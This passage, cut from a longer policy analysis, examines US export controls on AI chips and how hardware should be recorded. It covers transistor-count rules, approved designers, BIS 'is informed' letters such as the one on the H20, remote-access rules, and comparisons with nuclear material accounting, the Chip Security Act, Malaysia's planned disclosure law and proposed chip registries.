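- The designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS initially approved 33 companies, including NVIDIA, Apple and Boeing.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted places, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher in later years for packages without HBM.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies packages the chip and attests to the same limits.

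Nobody has to count the transistors. The rule uses an approximation:

approximated transistor count = transistors that the process can fit per square millimetre × die area

Suppose a process can fit 130 million transistors per square millimetre. A 150-square-millimetre die then counts as 19.5 billion transistors, even if the designer left much of it sparse. Two such dies in one package count as 39 billion, because the exporter must add them up. A package made with this process reaches 30 billion at about 231 square millimetres of silicon.

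| Chip | Designer | Packager | Result under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Approved | Foundry | Presumption overcome, but covered because of its TPP |
| Phone chip | Approved | Any | Presumption overcome; not covered if its figures are below the limits |
| Car camera chip, 19.5 billion transistors | Neither approved nor authorized | Foundry | Presumption overcome |
| The same chip | Neither approved nor authorized | Unapproved company | Presumed covered |
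| Two of these dies together, no HBM, exported in 2026 | Neither approved nor authorized | Foundry | Presumed covered |

The car camera chip performs the same in both rows, but its treatment changes because BIS trusts one packager's attestation and not the other's. This makes sense if the aim is to stop false declarations, but it favors established companies. When choosing which companies to approve, BIS and other agencies considered whether the applicant had a "longstanding history" of buying advanced chips, which a start-up can't have.

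### Approved and authorized designers

Authorized status was BIS's temporary solution for designers it had not yet vetted. A company qualifies if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two country groups made up mostly of US allies and partners, and has no parent or location in a restricted country. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry fills in a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying.

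After 31 December 2026, a designer must also have applied for approval to be authorized, and it keeps that status for only 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline from 13 April 2026. The agency wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications.

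A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 keeps its status until 29 June 2027. If the 180 days always run from the application, one that applied on 1 August 2026 loses its status on 28 January 2027, five months earlier. The rule thus rewards companies for applying late, which can only worsen a backlog. A designer also loses its status through no fault of its own if BIS takes longer than 180 days to decide. A drafter could avoid both problems by letting the status continue until BIS decides.

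### Narrower routes from November 2026

The November 2026 rule left designers in places where advanced chips require a licence with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule aims to oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries. National Law Review (2026) describes the change as closing one of three routes by which Chinese companies could get computing power, which was to design a chip and have a foundry outside China make it. The other two were renting chips and diverting them.

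The change also affects designers in friendlier countries such as Israel, whose companies already couldn't become authorized under the January 2025 rule. That restriction matters much more under the November rule, which requires a licence, for any destination, when a foundry or packager transfers certain paragraph .a chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS hasn't already approved.

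Suppose the car camera chip comes from an Israeli start-up. Under the January 2025 rule, the foundry could package it, attest that it has 19.5 billion transistors and ship it. If the November rule disallows this attestation for designers based in Israel, either the start-up needs approval or the foundry needs a licence, even though the chip may be far below the limits in 3A090.

BIS's reasoning in 2025 makes it hard to justify closing that route. The agency wrote that a foundry that does its own packaging "will know definitively" whether the finished product exceeds the transistor limit, and this is true whatever the designer's country. The country does affect the risk that the designer is a front company, but a front company gains little from ordering chips that are too small to matter. The stronger reason for the change is that someone could later connect many small chips, which the transistor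 limit doesn't prevent.

### Control by letter

BIS can also control an unlisted item by writing to its seller. The "is informed" provisions of the EAR let the agency require a licence for a specified item because of an unacceptable risk that someone will use it for certain purposes.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, "or combination thereof". The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. NVIDIA disclosed the requirement in a filing to investors on 15 April.

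The H20's TPP had kept it below the published limits, so the government chose measures on which the chip was strong, namely its memory speed and its ability to exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips. The words "or combination thereof" are puzzling. If matching the H20 on either figure is enough for a chip to be covered, any chip that isn't covered must be below the H20 on both. Any sensible combination of the two figures would then also be lower than the H20's, so the words add nothing. If they mean something else, companies had no published formula for working it out.

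The letter took effect at once, whereas BIS had needed a year to cover the A800 and H800 by changing the entry. A letter also gives buyers less time to stockpile. But it didn't help the government reach its decision faster, and the H20 had been on sale for about a year by then.

The loss of predictability was expensive for NVIDIA, which had designed the H20 to comply with published limits and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments. The company did have some warning, because Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) had described a "gray zone" of chips below the new density threshold that might "contravene the original intention of the rule" and face later restrictions. In July 2025, three months after the letter, NVIDIA announced that the government had assured the company it would grant licences.

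A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with an equivalent chip can keep selling until it gets a letter too. Other companies may never learn the criteria. They learned about the H20 letter because NVIDIA has to tell its shareholders about large losses, but a private company could have kept the letter secret. A drafter could limit these problems and still let the agency act quickly by making each letter expire after, say, 180 days unless the agency publishes the criteria as a rule.

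BIS has extended its practice of imposing controls by informing companies individually. WilmerHale reports that the November 2026 rule lets the agency impose the new data-centre control this way, as well as by amending the regulations.

### "Remote access" and "for an entity"

The November rule has "remote access" in its title but, as WilmerHale notes, doesn't define the term. It usually means renting the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre. It is less clear whether the term also covers using a finished online service. Suppose a French chatbot company runs 5,000 H100s, and Chinese companies send a fifth of the requests. If every request counts as access to computing power, those companies receive the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, which is above the 12 million limit. If access means being able to run one's own programs, none of their use counts as access.

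The dispute over "for an entity" is more serious because it affects past transactions. The phrase comes from section 744.23, the older control that BIS now applies if a Chinese company buys the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. That section dates from October 2023, and BIS wrote in November 2026 that the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" chips going to such companies as recipients or end users. BIS advised anyone who had broken the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

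Suppose a Malaysian data centre imported 2,000 H100s in 2024 to rent 1,100 of them to a Chinese company. That is 55 percent of the chips, so on BIS's reading the exporter needed a licence if it knew about the plan. Many companies apparently believed such arrangements were legal. National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention computing sold as a service, and objects that BIS is in effect applying a new prohibition retroactively. Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about earlier data centres "significant but contestable".

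BIS's own earlier statements support these objections. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the agency's old advice on cloud computing to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. The article concludes that US export controls did not stop data centres from serving such customers before November 2026. Jones Day likewise says the new rule addresses a gap.

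BIS could reasonably reply that the 2009 opinion addressed whether a cloud company exports something when it rents out a computer, while section 744.23 covers the earlier shipment of the chip. Renting out computing power can be unregulated even if a supplier needs a licence to ship chips for that purpose. The word "for" is also broader than "to". In ordinary English, a supplier that sends chips to Malaysia at a Chinese company's request is sending them for that company.

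The 50 percent figure is harder to defend. Nobody could have worked it out from the phrase "for an entity", which would fit a customer with 30 percent of the capacity just as well. BIS's broad reading of the phrase is plausible, but the precise limit looks like a new rule, and applying it to shipments from 2023 seems unfair. American courts may agree, because the Supreme Court held in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if it would cause "unfair surprise".

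Companies now have to decide whether to report old transactions without knowing whether those transactions broke the law. BIS could have avoided much of this uncertainty by applying the 50 percent test only from November 2026 and pursuing older cases only if the Chinese company had ordered or paid for the chips.

### Settling doubtful cases in advance

A technical definition that replaces a vague term can be precise and still wrong. In October 2022 BIS defined advanced DRAM as memory with an "18 nm half-pitch" or less. This is an industry label for a generation of chips, and manufacturers don't all use it in the same way. In December 2024 the agency replaced the label with two measurable figures from an industry roadmap. It then found that actual products of that generation differed from the roadmap, and corrected the figures in January 2025.

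| | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one memory cell (square micrometres) | Less than 0.0019 | Less than 0.0026 |
| Storage per square millimetre (gigabits) | More than 0.288 | More than 0.20 |
| Vertical connections through the die | Not considered | More than 3,000 |

A chip that meets any one of these tests falls within the definition. A memory chip with a cell area of 0.0022 and a density of 0.25 was therefore outside the definition in December and inside it in January. BIS also had to change "gigabytes" to "gigabits" in a note, an eightfold difference. Measurable figures still have an advantage over the old label, because a manufacturer can see immediately which products a correction affects.

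Worked examples are quicker to publish than definitions and can deal with unusual cases, as the answer about SRAM did. But they often come late. BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left companies unsure whether an older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China still applied. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance about a year later confirming that the requirement still applied. Companies may also find it risky to rely on guidance, given what happened to the cloud opinion of 2009.

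An exporter can instead ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion about its own product. The answer is much firmer but covers only the facts in the request, and it may take months. Chip designers also apply by requesting an advisory opinion. BIS estimated that extending their deadline would bring 75 more requests and 38 more hours of work for applicants, or half an hour each. This estimate is hard to believe, since applicants have to document their ownership and record-keeping and promise to comply with detailed conditions.

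None of these remedies helps a holder who can't measure the item. A foundry needs an attestation from someone who knows, and an exporter may need an independent laboratory test like the one BIS required in January 2026 for some sales to China.

Legislators can also give an agency the power to update definitions. Critics of fixed technical numbers in laws say the numbers will be obsolete within a few years, and that a law should state broad aims and leave the details to officials. Supporters reply that a law can include numbers and let the agency change them, so that companies know from the first day which products are covered. Adjustable numbers seem better for hardware, because a broad aim such as "chips important for AI" would leave it unclear which graphics cards are covered.

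The main objection to delegation is that officials could expand a rule far beyond what legislators intended. BIS already has wide discretion. Its export rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult the public in advance, and many take effect on publication. Greenberg Traurig notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five in the November rule after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Defenders of delegation reply that smugglers and chip designers react within months, while Congress can take years to pass a bill.

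Legislators can limit the agency's power without removing it. For example, a law could set a TPP limit of 4,800, let the agency lower it by at most half each year, and require 90 days' notice with published reasons. In the first year, however, the agency could lower the limit only to 2,400, and the H20 would still fall 32 below it. Lowering the limit enough to cover the H20 would also cover chips with slower memory that are much less useful for running large models. A power to add a new measure, such as memory bandwidth, would have been more useful here than a power to change the TPP limit, but it would also give the agency much more freedom. Legislators could require a full public consultation before the agency adds a measure permanently, and let it add one temporarily without waiting.

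## What must be recorded, and in what units

A rule that covers exactly the right hardware can still achieve little if the records don't show where that hardware went. Suppose a company delivers 100 DGX H100 servers, containing 800 H100s, and an inspector visits the data hall two years later. The unit used to record the delivery determines what the inspector can check. The table assumes a price of $25,000 per H100.

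| Unit | Entry for this delivery | What the inspector can check | What the inspector can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 800 numbers | Whether these are the chips that arrived | A number copied onto another chip |
| Count | 800 accelerators | Whether 800 are still there | Working chips swapped for broken or slower ones |
| Aggregate TPP | 12,665,600 | Whether the hall has the same capacity | A different mix of chips with the same total |
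| Money value | $20 million | Whether the invoice and payment agree | Almost anything that happens after the sale |
| Weight | 13 tonnes of servers | Whether the shipment was roughly complete | Missing chips replaced by scrap metal |

Aggregate TPP works well for a limit on computing power because totals for different chips can be added. It is a poor way to identify particular hardware, since about 352 B200s or 5,349 H20s would give nearly the same figure as 800 H100s. Dollar value is worse because prices change. If the price of an H100 fell to $20,000, a $20 million entry would represent 1,000 chips instead of 800.

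Serial numbers are the strongest of these records, but their strength depends on where the number is. Anyone can move a sticker, and although software can read a number from the chip itself, the owner controls the computer that displays it. An H100 can also sign messages with a secret key stored in the chip. The key is much harder to copy, so an inspector could send 800 random messages and check the signatures.

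### Numbers for computers, dollars for parts

American export officials have long measured computers by number and their parts by dollar value, as in the main entries of the 2008 control list's computer chapter. Dollar value was a reasonable way to add up fans, boards and cases, which have little else in common, but it works badly when one part matters far more than the rest. A million dollars' worth of parts could be 40 H100s or 50,000 fans at $20 each.

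Licence applications still record some parts by value. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, which reproduces the rules as of August 2026, a company that reexports a foreign-made product with American spare parts above a certain allowance must state the value of those parts, but their quantity only "if appropriate". The applicant can write "Unknown" for the quantity of the foreign-made product itself, and can give a range of values if the American content varies.

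Other US reports count units. According to BIS, reports on exports to countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group of about 40 states, give the control list paragraph and the number of units. The first export of a technology to a recipient counts as one unit, so a page of notes and the plans for a whole factory would each be recorded as one unit. There is also a precedent for tracking individual machines. eCFR's *High performance computers* describes post-shipment reports in which exporters list certain computers sent to a group of countries that includes China by model and serial number.

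For AI hardware, applicants must add up the TPP of every chip and state the total for each export item. A DGX H100 has eight chips of 15,832 TPP each, or 126,656 in total, so 100 servers have 12,665,600. The application also gives the number of servers, so an official can check one figure against the other. If it lists 100 servers and 25.3 million TPP, the applicant probably used speeds with sparsity. If it lists 6.3 million, either the servers have only half their chips or someone made a mistake.

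Applicants must also attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. An application for a computer must also state its adjusted peak performance, the older measure based on 64-bit arithmetic, so the file on one AI server can contain two quite different performance figures.

None of these fields identifies a particular accelerator. A licence for 100 servers could match any 100 servers of the same model, and an official who later found one in the wrong country couldn't tell from the application whether it came from that order. The seller may well have the serial numbers in its warranty records, but the government depends on the seller to keep them and hand them over.

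### Item and bulk accounting in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar choice for decades. They count and identify objects that stay intact, such as sealed fuel assemblies with serial numbers (item accounting), and they weigh and sample material that changes form, such as powder, liquid or gas (bulk accounting). The rules come from INFCIRC/153, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) model from the early 1970s for its inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

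Both methods compare what the books say should be present with what inspectors find:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock found

For individually counted items, the difference between expected and actual stock should be zero. If a store starts with 200 fuel assemblies, receives 50 and ships 60, it should have 190. If it has 189, one is missing, and the serial numbers show which.

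For bulk material, the recorded and measured amounts almost never match exactly, because scales are imperfect and material sticks to pipes. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent of throughput at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. At a plant handling 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, that is 80 kilograms, or ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. A thief could take enough for several weapons without making the annual discrepancy look suspicious. Such plants therefore also need seals, cameras and frequent inspections, which INFCIRC/153 treats as complements to the accounts.

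INFCIRC/153 also exempts small amounts. A state can ask the IAEA to release gram quantities used as sensors in instruments. It can also ask for a general exemption, with these maximum totals for the whole state at any time:

- 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium together
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium and slightly depleted uranium
- 20 tonnes of more strongly depleted uranium
- 20 tonnes of thorium

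The 1-kilogram allowance is a weighted total, much as TPP is weighted by bit length. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to at least 20 percent counts by its weight times its enrichment, so 2 kilograms at 50 percent use up the whole allowance. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent counts by its weight times a factor of five times the square of its enrichment. At 4 percent that factor is 0.008, so a state could exempt 125 kilograms of uranium.

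The rules are lighter for ore. Until uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, a state mostly has to report only its exports and imports. Full accounting starts once the material reaches that purity and ends when it has been used up, diluted, or can no longer practicably be recovered.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with an AI treaty would be no harder than problems states have already managed in nuclear arms control. That preparation includes developing ways to inspect hardware without exposing its owner's secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly.

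Finished accelerators are easier to account for than bulk materials because they are discrete items, with no losses to evaporation or residue in pipes. The amount unaccounted for should be zero, and every missing chip is a finding that somebody has to explain.

A chip factory is more like a bulk plant. One silicon wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an H100's, and some of them always fail. If a factory processes 1,000 wafers and an inspector knows only that 60 to 65 percent of the dies work, the output could be anywhere from 36,000 to 39,000 good dies, and up to 3,000 could be removed without a discrepancy in the records. The inspector can narrow the range by watching the machines that test the dies, but chipmakers closely guard their failure rates.

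The comparison with nuclear material accounting is weakest on what counts as misuse. Someone who wants a bomb has to take plutonium out of the civilian plant, or at least put it through a process that inspectors can look for. An H100 can switch from permitted to forbidden work without leaving its rack, and its new user can be on another continent. Perfect records of 800 serial numbers would show that all 800 chips were where they should be, but not what they had computed.

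There is also no fixed number of chips equivalent to the 8 kilograms of plutonium, because better training methods reduce the number that a given model needs. Plutonium also gives off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border, while a crate of accelerators looks much like any other crate of electronics.

The nuclear exemption is useful to drafters because its limit applies to the whole state. That limit is 1 kilogram, an eighth of the 8 kilograms taken as enough for a bomb. About 290 H100s could reach the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in 100 days, so an equivalent limit would be about 36 H100s for an entire country. The draft instead starts monitoring at 16 H100s per cluster, so 100 owners with 15 each could keep 1,500 unmonitored.

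Some national cap on exempt chips seems worth having, though 36 would be far too low for any country with a few university laboratories. Somebody would have to count the exempt chips to know whether the country is below the cap. The state already has to do this for nuclear material, because it must request the exemption itself. Small owners of chips could be treated the same way, with no inspections or monthly reports but a single entry in a national count.

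### The Center for AI Policy's model laws

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote two model laws that would give a government agency powers over hardware. Its 2024 text, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, is the more widely discussed. The group's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists hardware monitoring and reporting among its main provisions.

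The act defines a "high-performance AI chip" and a "major AI hardware cluster" by technical thresholds, which the agency's administrator could change by regulation. In *RTFB*, a clause-by-clause commentary, the blogger Zvi (2024) objects that the yearly review of the related thresholds for "high-concern" AI systems covers only whether they are adequate. He wants officials to also consider whether they are still necessary, so that thresholds could be relaxed when they no longer served a purpose.

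Developers of high-concern systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the finished model and deployment. The hardware permit would cover one specific collection of hardware. In Zvi's paraphrase, an owner who wanted to "substantially change, add to or supplement" that collection would have to apply again.

That wording leaves much unclear for the 100-server hall. Replacing a failed H100 with another H100 is surely not a substantial change. Adding two servers raises the total by 2 percent, but it isn't clear whether "substantially" also applies to additions. If it doesn't, adding two servers requires a new permit, and adding spare memory might too. An extra switch adds no TPP, but it could connect the hall to another one and double the collection. A drafter could cover these cases by defining a substantial change as more than 10 percent additional TPP, or any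 new fast link to another cluster.

The grounds for granting a permit are also mostly undefined. The agency would consider the applicant's plans for identifying customers, cybersecurity and preventing physical theft. Zvi thinks these are good criteria if officials apply them objectively, but complains that the text lists what goes into a score but not what score is enough. This matters for record-keeping because a plan against theft could mean a locked door or a weekly count of serial numbers.

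Some applicants, such as those working on weather forecasting, fraud detection or recommendation engines, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Zvi objects that a system's declared purpose is a poor guide to what else it could do. The same objection applies to the recommender exemption in the November 2026 export rule.

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), an updated version called the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act, keeps hardware monitoring but bases permits on independent private audits. An auditor can examine an inventory more often and in more detail than a small agency could. The usual weakness of private audits is that the audited company tends to pay for them.

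### Reports in the November 2026 rule

For shipments to American-owned recipients in Malaysia and the other four added countries, National Law Review lists what the exporter's monthly reports must contain:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the control list entry, down to the paragraph
- the product name and SKU, the seller's code for a product version
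- TPP
- quantity
- the date of the transaction

The list covers ownership well but does not identify individual units. It contains no serial number, and every unit of a product version has the same SKU. BIS could therefore count the H100 servers that went to an American company in Malaysia, but if one turned up in Shenzhen, BIS could not tell from the reports alone who had owned it.

The reports also record only deliveries. A replacement chip shipped from abroad needs a new entry, but the reports don't record the removal of the broken chip. The American company needs a licence to sell a server to a local firm, because the licence requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, but nobody has to report it if the company crushes the server.

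According to Katten, exporters that rely on the exemption for commercial recommender systems must instead report the customer's name, the aggregate TPP that the data centre provides and the checks they carried out. The aggregate TPP is the important field because BIS wants to know how much computing power it has let through based on a declared use.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its central clause, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on any "covered integrated circuit product" before it is "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". Exporters would also have to tell BIS if a product had been diverted or tampered with, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*.

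The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in 2026. The bill would require chipmakers to share credible information about potential diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland reported that the bill had changed little before congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December, but it probably will.

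Location verification requires telling chips apart, so the act would amount to item accounting even if nobody recorded serial numbers. It would also affect resale more than a one-time export report does. Read literally, the 2025 clause would apply to an H100 that went to Singapore in 2023 if its owner wanted to resell it there in 2027. The clause allows for "techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time of enactment, which for older chips would presumably mean software.

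A scrapped chip is hard to distinguish from one that a smuggler has unplugged, because both stop responding to location requests. If 2 percent of chips fail each year, then out of a million chips abroad, 20,000 would permanently stop responding each year for innocent reasons. Unless owners report the chips they scrap, BIS will have trouble finding a few hundred smuggled chips among those 20,000.

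### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the planned disclosure law on 12 November 2026. Reuters lists operators, locations and GPU numbers as the information to be disclosed, and The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds electricity use. The Vanguard USA article also reports that 55 of 117 approved data-centre projects are already operating.

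Electricity use is an attractive field because it can be checked against the power company's meter, but the check is rough. If 100 servers draw 1.02 megawatts at full power, 200 of the same servers draw as much at half power, and cooling adds an amount that depends on the building. The Vanguard USA cites the technology site Tom's Hardware, which calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of accelerators from power alone. It also points out that Johari didn't mention models, serial numbers or inspections.

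A count of GPUs is a weak record unless it also gives their models, because an operator could replace 800 imported H100s with 800 older chips and the count would stay the same. Johari says some tenants have done something similar by renting space in data centres, importing GPUs and then reexporting them. In such cases the operator may not know what its tenants have installed. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times says that companies providing only the building often can't see who uses the computing power, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators.

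For now, the government would have to reconstruct such exports from customs paperwork. In Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*, Johari says that investigators will look at shipping manifests and declarations, and that he has not yet seen a document showing that a tenant traded chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that on 1 December he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and asked the United States for a list of buyers. The ministry wants to use the list to create registry records.

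This request would give Malaysia the recipients' figures, which are half of the data needed for a standard check in nuclear safeguards. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors compare what a sender says it shipped with what the recipient says it received. BIS will have the senders' figures, from its monthly reports for American-owned buyers and from licence files for other buyers. The two governments would still need a common unit, because an exporter might report 100 servers where the Malaysian operator reports 800 GPUs. They could convert between the two using the product name, if both records contain it.

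### Proposed chip registries

Most of the draft treaties include a chip registry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests a registry in which producers and sellers would report every transfer, and each chip would carry a unique identifier that is hard to remove. The table compares this kind of registry with the three sets of rules above.

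| | November 2026 rule | Chip Security Act | Malaysia's plan | Chip registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Exporter | Exporter and chipmaker | Data-centre operator | Makers, sellers and perhaps owners |
| Trigger | Delivery to an American-owned recipient in five countries | Diversion or tampering | Import of GPUs | Production and each transfer |
| Main fields | Parties, product, TPP, quantity, date | Location, and what went wrong | Operator, location, number of GPUs, electricity | Identifier, owner, location |
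| Resale | New report or a licence | Location verification first, if abroad | No field announced | New entry |
| Repair | A replacement from abroad counts as a delivery | The same for a replacement | No field announced | One identifier out, another in |
| Scrapping | No field | The chip stops answering | No field announced | Entry closes if the owner reports it |

A registry is the only one of the four that could follow a chip through its whole life, but its accuracy depends on second-hand sales being reported. The original seller is a large company with a compliance department, while the third owner may be a dealer who has never heard of the registry. Requiring both seller and buyer to report each transfer would help, because a report from only one of them would show that the other had failed to file.

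### An order of 100 servers, line by line

Suppose an American company exports the following to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company: 100 DGX H100 servers, 40 network switches, 2,000 cables, 64 spare memory modules and 20 kilograms of screws and washers. The servers contain 800 H100s, 200 central processors and 1,000 network cards. Assume that none of the network equipment needs a licence for other reasons, such as encryption, and that both the Chip Security Act and Malaysia's plan are in force.

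| Line | US monthly report | Chip Security Act | Malaysia's plan | Chip registry | Customs declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 servers | Product, quantity, TPP | Location | No | No | Number and value |
| 800 H100s inside them | Only through the servers | Location | 800 GPUs | 800 identifiers | No separate line |
| 200 processors inside them | No | No | No | No | No separate line |
| 1,000 network cards inside them | No | No | No | No | No separate line |
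| 40 switches | No | No | No | No | Number and value |
| 2,000 cables | No | No | No | No | Quantity and value |
| 64 memory modules | No | No | No | No | Quantity and value |
| 20 kg of fasteners | No | No | No | No | Weight and value |

Only accelerators and the servers that contain them have records made specifically for tracking AI hardware. Everything else appears only in customs paperwork, if at all. Fasteners may be missing even from US export filings, which generally leave out goods worth $2,500 or less per commodity code if they need no licence.

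If the buyer were Malaysian instead of American, the exporter would need a licence and would have to attach the purchase order. The purchase order might well list all five kinds of goods, including the screws. No other document would show a government the whole order, but the licence would limit only the quantity of servers.

If the data centre rented all 800 H100s to a Chinese company, the total of 12,665,600 TPP would exceed the 12,000,000 limit for such customers. It could rent out 94 of the servers (11,905,664 TPP) without exceeding the limit, but not 95. Checking this requires rental records, because the delivery report and a list of serial numbers describe what the data centre has, while the limit applies to what it provides to one group of customers.

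Most of the missing lines matter little. The 200 processors add nothing to a record that already contains the servers, and listing 64 memory modules would add little information. The switches are the best candidate for an additional line. If each accelerator has its own connection and each switch has 64 ports, a common design for 800 accelerators needs 38 switches, with 25 next to the servers and 13 to connect those. If a hall declared 800 accelerators but had 80 such switches, that would be a reason to ask why but not proof of anything, because the hall might have a large storage network. A count for the whole site would be enough for this purpose, without serial numbers.

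Repairs are a bigger problem for the records than missing cables. Suppose that 24 of the H100s fail in the first two years and the exporter sends 24 replacements, taking the broken ones back to the United States. An inspector who then visits finds 797. The correct calculation is:

800 delivered + 24 replacements − 24 returned − 797 found = 3 unaccounted for

An inspector who had only the monthly delivery reports would expect 824 items and find 27 missing, 24 of which had been returned. A count of returns would reduce the gap to three, but the owner could say that any three of the 824 had been scrapped. If deliveries and returns were recorded by serial number, the inspector would know which three to ask about and could check whether any had since turned up in another country. The owner would have to record 24 extra lines in two years.
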